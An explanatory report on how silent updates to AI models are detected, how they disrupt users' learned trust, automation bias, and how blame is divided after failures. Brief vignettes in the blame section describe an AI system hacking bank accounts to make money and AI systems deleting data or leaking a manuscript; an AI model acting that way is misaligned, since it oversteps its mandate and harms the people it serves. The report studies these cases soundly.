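Some APIs return the reply along with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely candidates for each *token* (a piece of text such as a short word). Chauvin and colleagues use these values to detect changes.

1. A monitoring program sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates.
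2. It repeats the request several times, because the values vary slightly even if nobody has changed the model. They depend partly on which other requests the computer is handling and on which computer handles them.
3. It collects another batch later. For each candidate token, it calculates the average log probability in each batch and the size of the difference between them. The average of these differences is the test score.
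4. It shuffles all the replies into two random batches, many times over, and recalculates the score. If the random batches rarely differ as much as the real ones did, the program concludes that something has changed.

A one-letter prompt is enough to detect that a model has changed, because most changes affect all its parameters. Retraining a model on computer code, for instance, will usually alter its response to "x".

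Chauvin and colleagues tested the log-probability method on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small models whose weights anyone can download. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.915 at telling altered models from the originals, while repeatedly giving the models an algebra exam scored 0.878. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the exam.

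The team then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They had no independent record of when the models changed, so they set a strict rule for reporting a change. Each hour, the program compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. It reported a change only if the resulting score was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average and large in absolute terms. It reported 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints from seven providers.

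This count could be too low because the rule ignores small changes. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the published parameters are fixed. The team found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

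A programmer, journalist or regulator could afford to run this test. At the GPT-4.1 price, monitoring all 189 endpoints for a year would cost about $26. But only 23 per cent of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider can also obstruct the test. In September 2025 OpenAI made checks of GPT-4.1 models more expensive on OpenRouter, though not on its own API, by requiring at least 16 tokens of output.

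The method is also better suited to changes that affect every request. Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025 at first affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. At that rate, a program that sent one request an hour would have a request misrouted about once every five days, which would probably not show up in a daily average.

### Tests that need only the replies

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for log probabilities by looking for *border inputs*, prompts for which a model has two or more almost equally likely first tokens. At a *temperature* of zero, a setting at which the model always chooses the most likely token, most prompts always produce the same first token. With a border input, rounding and small fluctuations can change which token is chosen. Even a slight change to the model can make it choose the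 same one every time.

To find border inputs, a program sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get differing replies. It then samples each of these 50 times to build a reference. For later checks, it sends five border inputs three times each and compares the replies with the reference. It needs several prompts because, even when two replies to a prompt are still equally likely, three samples will all match a quarter of the time.

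The researchers searched 131 endpoints and found border inputs on 73 to 78 per cent of them, depending on how thoroughly they searched. They had earlier monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Customers who relied on the model's name and did not read the notice would not have known about the change. Monitoring these inexpensive endpoints hourly would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year on average.

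*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares longer replies instead of single tokens. A user collects about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the API, and the same number from a reference, which can be the published model or the same API at an earlier date. The test counts the positions at which pairs of replies have different characters, then checks whether replies from different sources differ more than replies from the same source. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than $1. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed, but the team did not share its results with any provider before publication.

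Repeated requests may reveal a test to a dishonest provider, which could then answer them with the correct model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder to detect because it sends 100 ordinary prompts once each. The tester also generates 100 replies to each prompt on their own copy of the model, and scores every reply by how highly that copy ranks its tokens. They then find where the provider's reply to each prompt falls among the local ones. If the models are the same, these positions should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. The test requires a trusted copy of the model and a computer that can run it, so an outsider could not use it on ChatGPT or Claude. It also failed to reliably detect some lightly compressed models.

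| Test | What the tester needs | Field result |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | An API that returns log probabilities | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in over four months |
| Border-input tracking | Replies at low temperature, and a prompt with a tie | 8 changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days |
| Model equality testing | Replies from the published model or from an earlier date | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the published models |
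| Rank-based test | A local copy of the model | Flagged Llama at both providers tested, but not Mistral or Gemma at one provider each |

### A different model is not necessarily a worse one

None of these tests measures the quality of the answers. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between models' replies with the gap in the models' accuracy on a set of coding problems. The distance accounted for only about 39 per cent of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.392). They used the size of the gap but not its direction, so even a perfect correlation would not have shown which model was better.

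A harmless change can also trigger an alarm. When Zhu and colleagues checked a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, their own test found little difference, but Gao's test flagged the model every time. The cause was a missing space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position. When they restored the space, the difference almost disappeared. One of the changes that log-probability tracking detected was probably a superficial difference in how the model's tokens were converted to text.

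An alarm still matters to anyone who relies on an earlier evaluation. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one customers are using. A regulator that approved one version would want to know it had been replaced, even if the new version was better.

To find out whether the new version is worse, someone has to give it questions with known answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) observes that repeating such evaluations is usually expensive, which limits how many models and providers they can cover. Chauvin and colleagues report that one project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day at a cost of $5 a day and stopped after 40 days. A business could easily afford that, but a volunteer who monitors models for the public might not be able to.

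A cheap change detector can reduce the cost by showing when a full evaluation is worth running. The choice of questions matters too. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) compared several versions of language models and found that tests aimed at particular risks could reveal declines that did not show up in overall scores. The evidence is exploratory, but a deployer knows which failures would harm its customers and can write questions to test for them.

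The tenant who asks her chatbot fifty questions a week could do this on a small scale. If the chatbot's accuracy on such questions fell from 95 to 90 per cent, she would have a less than even chance of noticing from one week's answers, at the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate. A deployer could prepare several thousand questions and put them to a new version on the day it was released.

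## What an update does to a user's judgement and attention

Users may make worse decisions with a new version of a system even if the deployer has tested it on thousands of questions and found it more accurate than the old one. They have learned from experience when the old version was usually right, and the new version may make its mistakes in exactly those cases.

### How users learn when to trust a system

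A *mental model* of a system is a person's idea of how it behaves, including when it is likely to be wrong. Users build one by working with the system and seeing which outputs turn out to be right. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts whether patients will be readmitted to hospital. Its predictions are right 95 per cent of the time, and she uses them to decide who should join an expensive support programme. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors, so she may make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

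The doctor was sensible to concentrate on the doubtful cases, as is the tenant who learns which of her chatbot's answers to check. But the doctor improves on the software only if she overrules it in the right cases, and an update can change which cases those are.

### An experiment with a more accurate update

Bansal and colleagues tested this with an online game. They hired workers through MTurk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to decide whether box-like objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. The worker could accept it or choose "compute", which always produced the right answer but earned nothing. She saw her reward after each object.

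Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted could expect 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, the same as one who always chose "compute". To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed. The researchers set the true answers at random so that nobody could learn to do the task alone, but Marvin's errors followed a rule, such as being wrong about every blue square.

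Each worker judged 150 objects. At the 75th, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time. For one group, the rule for Marvin's errors stayed the same. For another, the update was compatible with what workers had learned. For example, if Marvin used to fail on blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For the remaining group, the update was incompatible, because Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right before.

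The compatible update improved the workers' results. Workers who received the incompatible update did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new rule. Their results fell after the update and later stabilised.

The payoffs help explain why the loss could be so large. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares, and a worker has learned to accept Marvin's advice on everything else. She earns 80 × 4 cents, or $3.20. In the worst case, the new version gets all the blue squares right and makes its 15 errors elsewhere. If she keeps her old habit, she accepts 65 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones, and earns only 20 cents. If the 15 errors are all among the blue squares, she still earns $3.20 with her old habit and can increase this to $3.40 by learning the new rule.

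The game was simpler than medicine, and much easier in one respect, because workers learned the result of every decision immediately. A clinician who learns five outcomes a week would need 15 weeks to see 75. But a clinician knows her field and might notice that a prediction makes no medical sense, which the workers could not do because the answers were random.

### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves the old version's successes with a *compatibility score*:

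C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

In the worst case above, the old Marvin judged 80 objects correctly and the new one judges 65 of those correctly, so C = 65/80, or about 0.81. The compatible update scores 80/80, or 1. Both new versions judge 85 objects in 100 correctly, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could not tell them apart.

An update with a high score can still harm one group of users or patients. If the doctor's software went from 950 correct predictions in 1,000 to 980, and all 20 remaining errors were new, its score would be 930/950, or about 0.98. All 20 errors could still be among the elderly patients whose predictions she has stopped checking. A developer could detect this by calculating the score separately for each group.

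The researchers also simulated updates on three prediction tasks and scored them. They trained an old version on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, using a simple statistical model (logistic regression) and a neural network, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

| Prediction task | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a convicted person will reoffend | 0.72 | 0.53 |
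| Whether a borrower will fail to repay | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Whether a patient will die in hospital | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The new version performed better in all six comparisons, but the new logistic regression model for hospital deaths was wrong on 60 per cent of the cases its predecessor had got right. The size of the improvement was a poor guide to compatibility, since the neural network for the same task improved even more and had the highest compatibility score. These compatibility scores may be lower than those of an ordinary update, because few developers would release a model trained on 200 examples and then replace it with one trained on 25 times as many.

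### Penalising new errors

A developer normally trains a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that grows as the model's predictions get further from the right answers. This calculation ignores what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old version got right)

The developer chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 2, a mistake on a case that the old version got right counts three times as much as the same mistake on a case it got wrong. Training therefore tends to preserve the old version's correct answers.

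This penalty can make the new version less accurate overall. In the three prediction tasks, the developer could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but the loss grew as the compatibility score approached its maximum. Bansal and colleagues conclude in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), the full version of their paper, that developers can use the penalty to make updates more compatible and still accurate. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this worked less well because the old model was less accurate and its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

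Hatherley points out that calculating the score requires knowing the correct answers, and doctors have no universally agreed definition of sepsis or test for it. Preserving old behaviour can also limit how much an update corrects for dataset shift. A developer therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up to avoid disrupting users. That choice affects both patients and clinicians, but clinicians usually cannot make it themselves.

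### How people revise their expectations

Averages can make relearning look smoother than it is for any one person. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 7,200 trials, a participant saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future.

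Participants left their estimates unchanged in 67.3 per cent of trials. Overall, they revised their estimates about half as far as a standard statistical rule recommended. When they did change an estimate, the change was on average almost as large as the rule recommended. They were more likely to change an estimate when the result differed sharply from what they had expected.

Biswas and colleagues warn that people may have learned something even if their estimate stays the same. They may have rounded the number or changed their minds too slightly to report it. But if people mainly revise their expectations after a surprise, a clinician who expects the software to be right will mostly revise hers when she learns of an error. The participants learned of every error immediately, but a clinician may not.

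People also notice when a familiar product changes. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) links negative reviews of a chatbot app to the version each reviewer was using. Ratings fluctuated between versions, and users often compared a new version with an earlier one in their complaints. Some reviewers thought the chatbot's conversation or memory had got worse, while others objected to advertisements or login problems. Negative reviews can show what disappointed people, but not how many users welcomed a change or failed to notice one.

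### Update opacity and the double-standard objection

Hatherley expects users to take longer to adapt when they can't find out why a system has changed. Under his definition of update opacity, even experts who inspect the system can't explain, in general, why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Common explanation tools do not solve this because they describe only the current version. For example, a tool can highlight the part of an X-ray that most affected today's result without showing why last month's result was different.

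A clinician who disagrees with her software already has to decide how much weight to give its output and her own judgement. After an update, she may also have to choose between the software's old and new outputs. Hatherley argues that users often don't know which version has the better record, so they can't always choose on that basis. The new version might be better across the whole population but worse for patients with a particular disease. He also worries that a tired user may accept the new output simply because it is new.

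One objection is that this holds software to a stricter standard than people. A specialist may give different advice from one month to the next without saying why. Medical organisations revise their guidelines for diseases such as diabetes, and doctors may follow the new guidelines without knowing why they changed.

Hatherley answers that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, recommendations on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, which left doctors confused and distrustful. He thinks software raises greater concerns than a specialist does, because she can answer questions about her advice and is less likely to change it dramatically in response to a small amount of new information. Software can also affect millions of decisions at once.

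His reply works better for specialists than for guidelines. A colleague's explanation may be mistaken, but a doctor can at least question it. Guidelines differ from software mainly because a doctor can usually read the old and new guidelines side by side, while a clinician whose software changed overnight can no longer consult the old version. The two can be similar in scale, since a national guideline can affect as many patients as software does.

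### Deciding when a change matters to users

Ferrario and Hatherley extend the idea of update opacity from the individual user to the organisations that manage the system. They describe update opacity as a failure to give people access to information they can use. The information may not exist, or it may be in a technical document that a clinician has no time to read in an emergency. They don't want organisations to announce every update, because too many notices would overload users.

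They propose that an organisation measure several aspects of a system when it first goes into use, and again after each update. It should tell users about the change if

Δ(m₀, mᵢ) > ε

where m₀ is the original set of measurements, mᵢ is the set after update i, Δ is the difference between them, and ε is a threshold the organisation has chosen. The rule covers updates that keep the system within its approved limits. An update that goes beyond those limits requires a stronger response, such as a new assessment.

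Their example is hospital software that recommends whether to treat a stroke patient locally, transfer them to a specialist centre, or keep monitoring them. A change to the CT scanners' software affects the data, so the developer retrains the model. Overall performance improves slightly, but the software now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an update raises accuracy from 92 to 93 per cent, and raises the share of patients over 75 whom the software would transfer from 30 to 38 per cent. If the organisation adds the two changes together, the difference is 9 points, so with a threshold of 5 points it must tell the clinicians. If it had measured only accuracy, the difference would have been 1 point and it would not have had to tell them. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that there is no single correct way to choose the measurements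 or the threshold, so organisations have to justify their choices case by case.

The rule also has a gap because it compares the system only with the original version. If the developer withdrew the stroke update after six months, the difference would return to zero and the rule would not require a notice, even though clinicians had spent those months getting used to the update. The organisation could close the gap by also comparing each update with the version it replaces.

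### Automation bias

A user who knows about an update may still accept outputs that she should reject. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice or miss a problem that the system did not flag.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8 per cent of questions correctly without help and 82.6 per cent with a language model. They were more willing to follow the model's answer when a citation appeared to support it. Their rate of adopting correct advice rose from 34 to 77 per cent, but their rate of resisting wrong advice fell from 92 to 35 per cent.

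This trade is worthwhile as long as the model is usually right. If an update made the model wrong more often but its citations stayed convincing, the same willingness to follow it would do more harm. The physicians judged for themselves whether a citation supported the answer, so part of the effect may come from answers that already seemed convincing.

Other experiments have deliberately given doctors wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a set of 40 AI suggestions, 12 of them wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

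Automation bias can also be much weaker. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, found clear automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure seemed to make the bias more severe but not more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a difference in frequency. In another pathology trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

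That is a very good result across all the readings, but the 12 harmful readings are a tenth of the cases in which the AI was wrong. If an update raised its error rate from 2.3 to 10 per cent and pathologists adopted its errors at the same rate as before, there would be about 53 harmful readings instead of 12. Pathologists might become more suspicious as errors became more common, but at first they would trust the new version as much as they had trusted the old one.

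### Effort, time and rare errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions on an annotation task. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer.

Finding an error takes more effort as errors become rarer. If one output in 20 is wrong, a user who takes two minutes to check each output spends an average of 40 minutes to find each error. If one in 200 is wrong, she spends almost seven hours. It may be reasonable for her to check less, particularly if she has patients waiting. But if an update then makes errors more common, she is less likely to find them than when the system was new.

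This is the usual worry about *vigilance*, a person's ability to stay alert for something that seldom happens. The safety report cites research from aviation and other monitoring work in which people overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag. That research supports the worry but doesn't show how quickly attention falls as errors become rarer. Dratsch's experiment can't show this either, because almost a third of the AI suggestions were wrong. A gradual loss of vigilance is therefore plausible for clinicians and users of language models, but these experiments have not measured it.

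Using AI well can also take more time. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer to complete them. A hospital that introduces AI to save time may leave its clinicians too little time to use it well.

### More code than people can review

Programmers face a similar problem, because AI tools can write code faster than people can read it. Before a team adds a change to its shared code, a colleague usually reviews it as a *pull request*, a proposal the team can accept or reject. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to these reviews at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI.

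The company announced its goal in June 2025 and measured progress by accepted pull requests per engineer per month. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests in a dataset of 802 programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each programmer's output before and after the programmer started using AI, and accounted for other trends by looking at colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

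Output rose by about 12 per cent when a programmer started using AI, then continued to grow. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By the end of the study, the company's labels attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many requests as before, and the additional requests were larger, so the amount of code to read probably more than doubled. Automated review came to cover more requests than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

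This is strong evidence that review became more demanding at this company, but not that the code got worse. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat. Automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people missed, human reviewers may previously have spent time on harmless changes, or some faults may not yet have appeared. The programmers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues cannot measure its effect on output exactly. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it gave staff unlimited use of AI tools.

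The study also doesn't show how programmers respond when their AI tool changes. Anthropic released several new models during the period, but its records did not show which model a programmer was using, so the researchers couldn't tell when anyone had switched. A reviewer using those records to find out whether a new model made different mistakes would have had the same problem.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8 per cent of programmers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results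 by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused much of it.

Reviewers may respond by using more AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of the programmers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 89 per cent checked whether AI comments on the requests were valid. Using AI for review can save time, but the reviewer now has to know the weaknesses of both the AI that wrote the code and the AI that checks it, and an update to either can make her knowledge out of date.

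### Whether training and explanations help

Bansal and colleagues think training users after every update will often be impractical. Updates may be too frequent, and each one may change the system's behaviour in many cases. The developer would also have to summarise the changes in a form people can understand, which is often impossible.

General education about AI, often called AI literacy, does not have to keep up with each release. A clinician could learn from it that updates happen and that a convincing answer may be wrong, but not that last night's update made the software worse for elderly patients. The annotation experiment suggests that people's attitudes to AI affect how carefully they check it. The experiment did not test whether a course would change those attitudes or lead to better decisions.

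According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations of an AI's answers can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking an answer is easier than doing the task alone. A chatbot's link to the official rule on rent notices would probably help the tenant, because she could read the rule in a minute. A highlighted area on a scan is less useful if the clinician still has to interpret the whole scan to check the AI's answer. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

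Hatherley suggests that hospitals may often do best with models simple enough for users to understand. A clinician could then see, for example, that a new version gives more weight to age. Simple models may be less accurate, though researchers disagree about how often. Hatherley argues that some loss of accuracy could be worthwhile if clinicians made better decisions with the simpler model.

Another approach is to ask people to decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. The approach may be particularly useful after an update, because the clinician's own assessment does not depend on how the old version behaved. But she has to assess every patient in full, so the software saves her less time.

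Showing users how a system has changed can also help. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people trained a simulated agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants corrected the agent's moves, and the researchers selected a new version that fitted those corrections. Some participants only received a notice of the update, while others watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep.

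The researchers showed participants the comparison on the grid they had just used to correct the agent, a random grid, or one chosen to make the difference between the versions as large as possible. When an update made the agent worse across a range of grids, people who saw the largest difference chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for those who saw the familiar grid. The familiar grid was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that grid. People also found it more helpful for seeing how their corrections had changed the agent, although it often misled them about the agent's general performance.

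The researchers told participants that updates could make the agent worse, and the task was much simpler than medicine or programming. The researchers also needed both versions of the agent and a way to score them to choose the most revealing comparison. A developer could prepare such comparisons for a hospital before an update.

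## Who is blamed and who pays when the check fails

If a user misses a faulty output and somebody is hurt, people are likely to ask why she did not catch it. The developer may have changed the system without telling her, or the deployer may have given her no means of checking it, but neither fact is obvious from the accident. She may take most of the blame even if a company pays most of the costs.

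### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can absorb the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology by leaving the blame with that person.

Elish draws the idea mainly from two accidents. The first was in March 1979, when a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that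 a clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot wrongly pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. It reached such a steep angle that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

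Elish mainly argues that automation has spread control among many people and machines while responsibility has stayed with the operator. US aviation rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Under the certification standards she describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can count as having malfunctioned.

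She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its display showed that no dose had been delivered when one had, so technicians repeated the treatment. Lawsuits and newspapers blamed the manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software.

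Elish chose her cases to illustrate a concept, so they can't show how often operators take undeserved blame. She writes about public perceptions, mostly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Neither of her main accidents involved a system that had changed after people learned to use it. A clinician whose sepsis software has become less accurate is in some ways closer to the Therac-25 technician than to the pilots, because neither the clinician nor the technician can see the fault. People might therefore blame the developer, but only if someone investigates, and a missed case of sepsis can easily be mistaken for an ordinary misjudgement by the clinician.

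### Avery's experiments on "fumble bias"

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery tested whether people with no stake in the technology also blame the operator. He asked US citizens eligible for jury service to read short descriptions of failures.

In the first experiment, 30 people read 16 reports of accidents involving a partly self-driving car. In every report the car's AI had told the driver to take over before the crash. Avery varied how often the driver normally had control, how difficult the situation was, and how much time passed between the handover and the crash. Participants marked who was at fault on a scale from 0, "definitely the human driver", to 100, "definitely the AI". He then repeated the experiment with new participants, replacing the AI on the scale with its developers or the company that created it.

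In another experiment, participants read about a judge who followed an adviser's recommendation to set bail at $40,000 for a 26-year-old Black man, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The man spent significant time in jail before the charges were dropped, and researchers later suspected racial bias. Half the participants read that the adviser was an AI, and the other half read that it was a human expert.

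| Person who had the final say | Other party on the scale | Participants | Average score (0 = all the person's fault, 50 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | The car's AI | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver | The AI's developers | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver | The company | 30 | 15.4 |
| Judge | AI adviser | 65 | 37.6 |
| Judge | Human adviser | 65 | 46.8 |

Avery calls this tendency "fumble bias". The comparison between the two advisers is the best evidence for it, because only the adviser differed. Participants also rated AI as much less capable of moral judgement than people, and they assigned more fault to parties with higher ratings. Avery suggests that people look for someone capable of moral wrongdoing and find only the operator.

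He also tried a remedy by having 40 new participants first read about research showing that handovers put the recipient at a disadvantage. Their average score in the bail case was 49.4, compared with 38.3 in a group that did not read about the research. The information stated plainly that handovers set people up to fail, so it was more like testimony from a defence expert than a neutral instruction from a judge.

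Calling these judgments biased assumes there is a correct way to assign the blame, which the experiments don't establish. In some of the accidents the driver had been in control for half an hour or more, so it was reasonable to hold her mainly responsible. The bail scenario stated that the judge was ultimately responsible and had to review every case. Unlike real jurors, participants heard no lawyers or witnesses and did not discuss the case with one another. Avery notes that discussion can push a group towards a more extreme view, so a real jury might blame the operator even more.

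*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* answers part of this objection. Its participants recognised that the driver had become less able to notice the danger and intervene, but still mainly blamed her, even when her mind had wandered unintentionally. Earlier studies that it cites found that people shifted responsibility to the vehicle or its manufacturer when the driver had no pedals, wheel or switch to override it with. People may therefore blame someone who had nominal power to intervene, whether or not that person could have used it in time.

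### Experiments that put more blame on the machine

The result depends on what people are asked to compare. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared an automated vehicle that made a mistake with a human driver who made one. People blamed the automated vehicle more, however difficult the situation was. In this study the car and the person drove separately, while in Avery's experiments they shared the driving.

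People can also blame the machine more than its user. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 participants judged a case where a user asked an AI system to make money and it did so by hacking into bank accounts. Their average blame ratings were 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user. The user had given a harmless instruction, the system had chosen the harmful method, and the user, unlike Avery's judge, had no output to approve.

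Sharing a task with AI can make people blame themselves. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, with no indication of which member had caused it. They gave the human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. The effect appeared even when participants imagined being the human member.

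Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to autonomy. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to choose its actions, so they assigned more of the responsibility to the person. Ratings of the AI's mind did not explain the effect, which makes Avery's explanation in terms of moral capacity less certain. The studies all used bank scenarios and were not preregistered, meaning the team had not publicly committed to its analysis beforehand.

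Users also blame one another. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), some participants thought that a person who got bad behaviour from an AI should have understood its limits or switched to another model. More experienced users often blamed poor prompting, while other participants blamed the programmer. Experience may make users more likely to blame each other after an update, since someone who got good results from the old version might assume that a person struggling with the new one is using it badly.

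### What happens to the blame people place on AI

A court can't make an AI system pay, so a jury that blames one must assign the AI's share to a person or a company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that share goes. They asked 199 Americans to each act as a juror in two of four cases. In one case, an AI system deleted business data, and in another, an AI system leaked an author's manuscript.

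Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36 per cent of them gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. They then learned that the AI could not legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Three participants who had started with identical figures in the leaked manuscript case revised them differently.

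| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another scaled up the remaining shares | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third shifted fault to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Suppose the author lost $100,000, and each party pays in proportion to its fault. The deployer owes her $55,000 under the second row. Under the last row, the deployer owes her $30,000, the user owes her $45,000, and she bears the remaining $25,000. If the user has no money, the author recovers only the $30,000 from the deployer.

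The victim, the user or both took on more fault than they had at first in 73 per cent of the verdicts that blamed the AI. A stricter measure, which counts only increases beyond proportional scaling, puts the figure at 27 per cent. The larger figure rests on the assumption that the deployer should inherit the AI's whole share. One participant agreed: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." Nguyen and colleagues do not fully commit to that view. They wrote two of the four cases so that the deployer had not contributed to the harm, and in those it could be correct not to blame the deployer.

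They propose *joint and several liability* for careless deployers and users of generative AI, which would let a victim collect everything she is owed from whichever of them can pay. In the last row of the table, the author could then recover $75,000 from the deployer. The rule would not help when jurors shift the blame to the victim alone, as they did in about a quarter of these verdicts.

In one study that Nguyen and colleagues review, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. In another, jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people who sued. A company may therefore pay more than a user and still benefit from the argument that the victim should have been more careful.

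### Corrective work before anything goes wrong

Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that Elish's account leaves out what people do before an accident. Workers continually correct automated systems, which prevents most failures, and the system then gets credit for being reliable. The paper focuses mainly on low-status workers such as data annotators and content moderators, who are paid, though often on short-term contracts.

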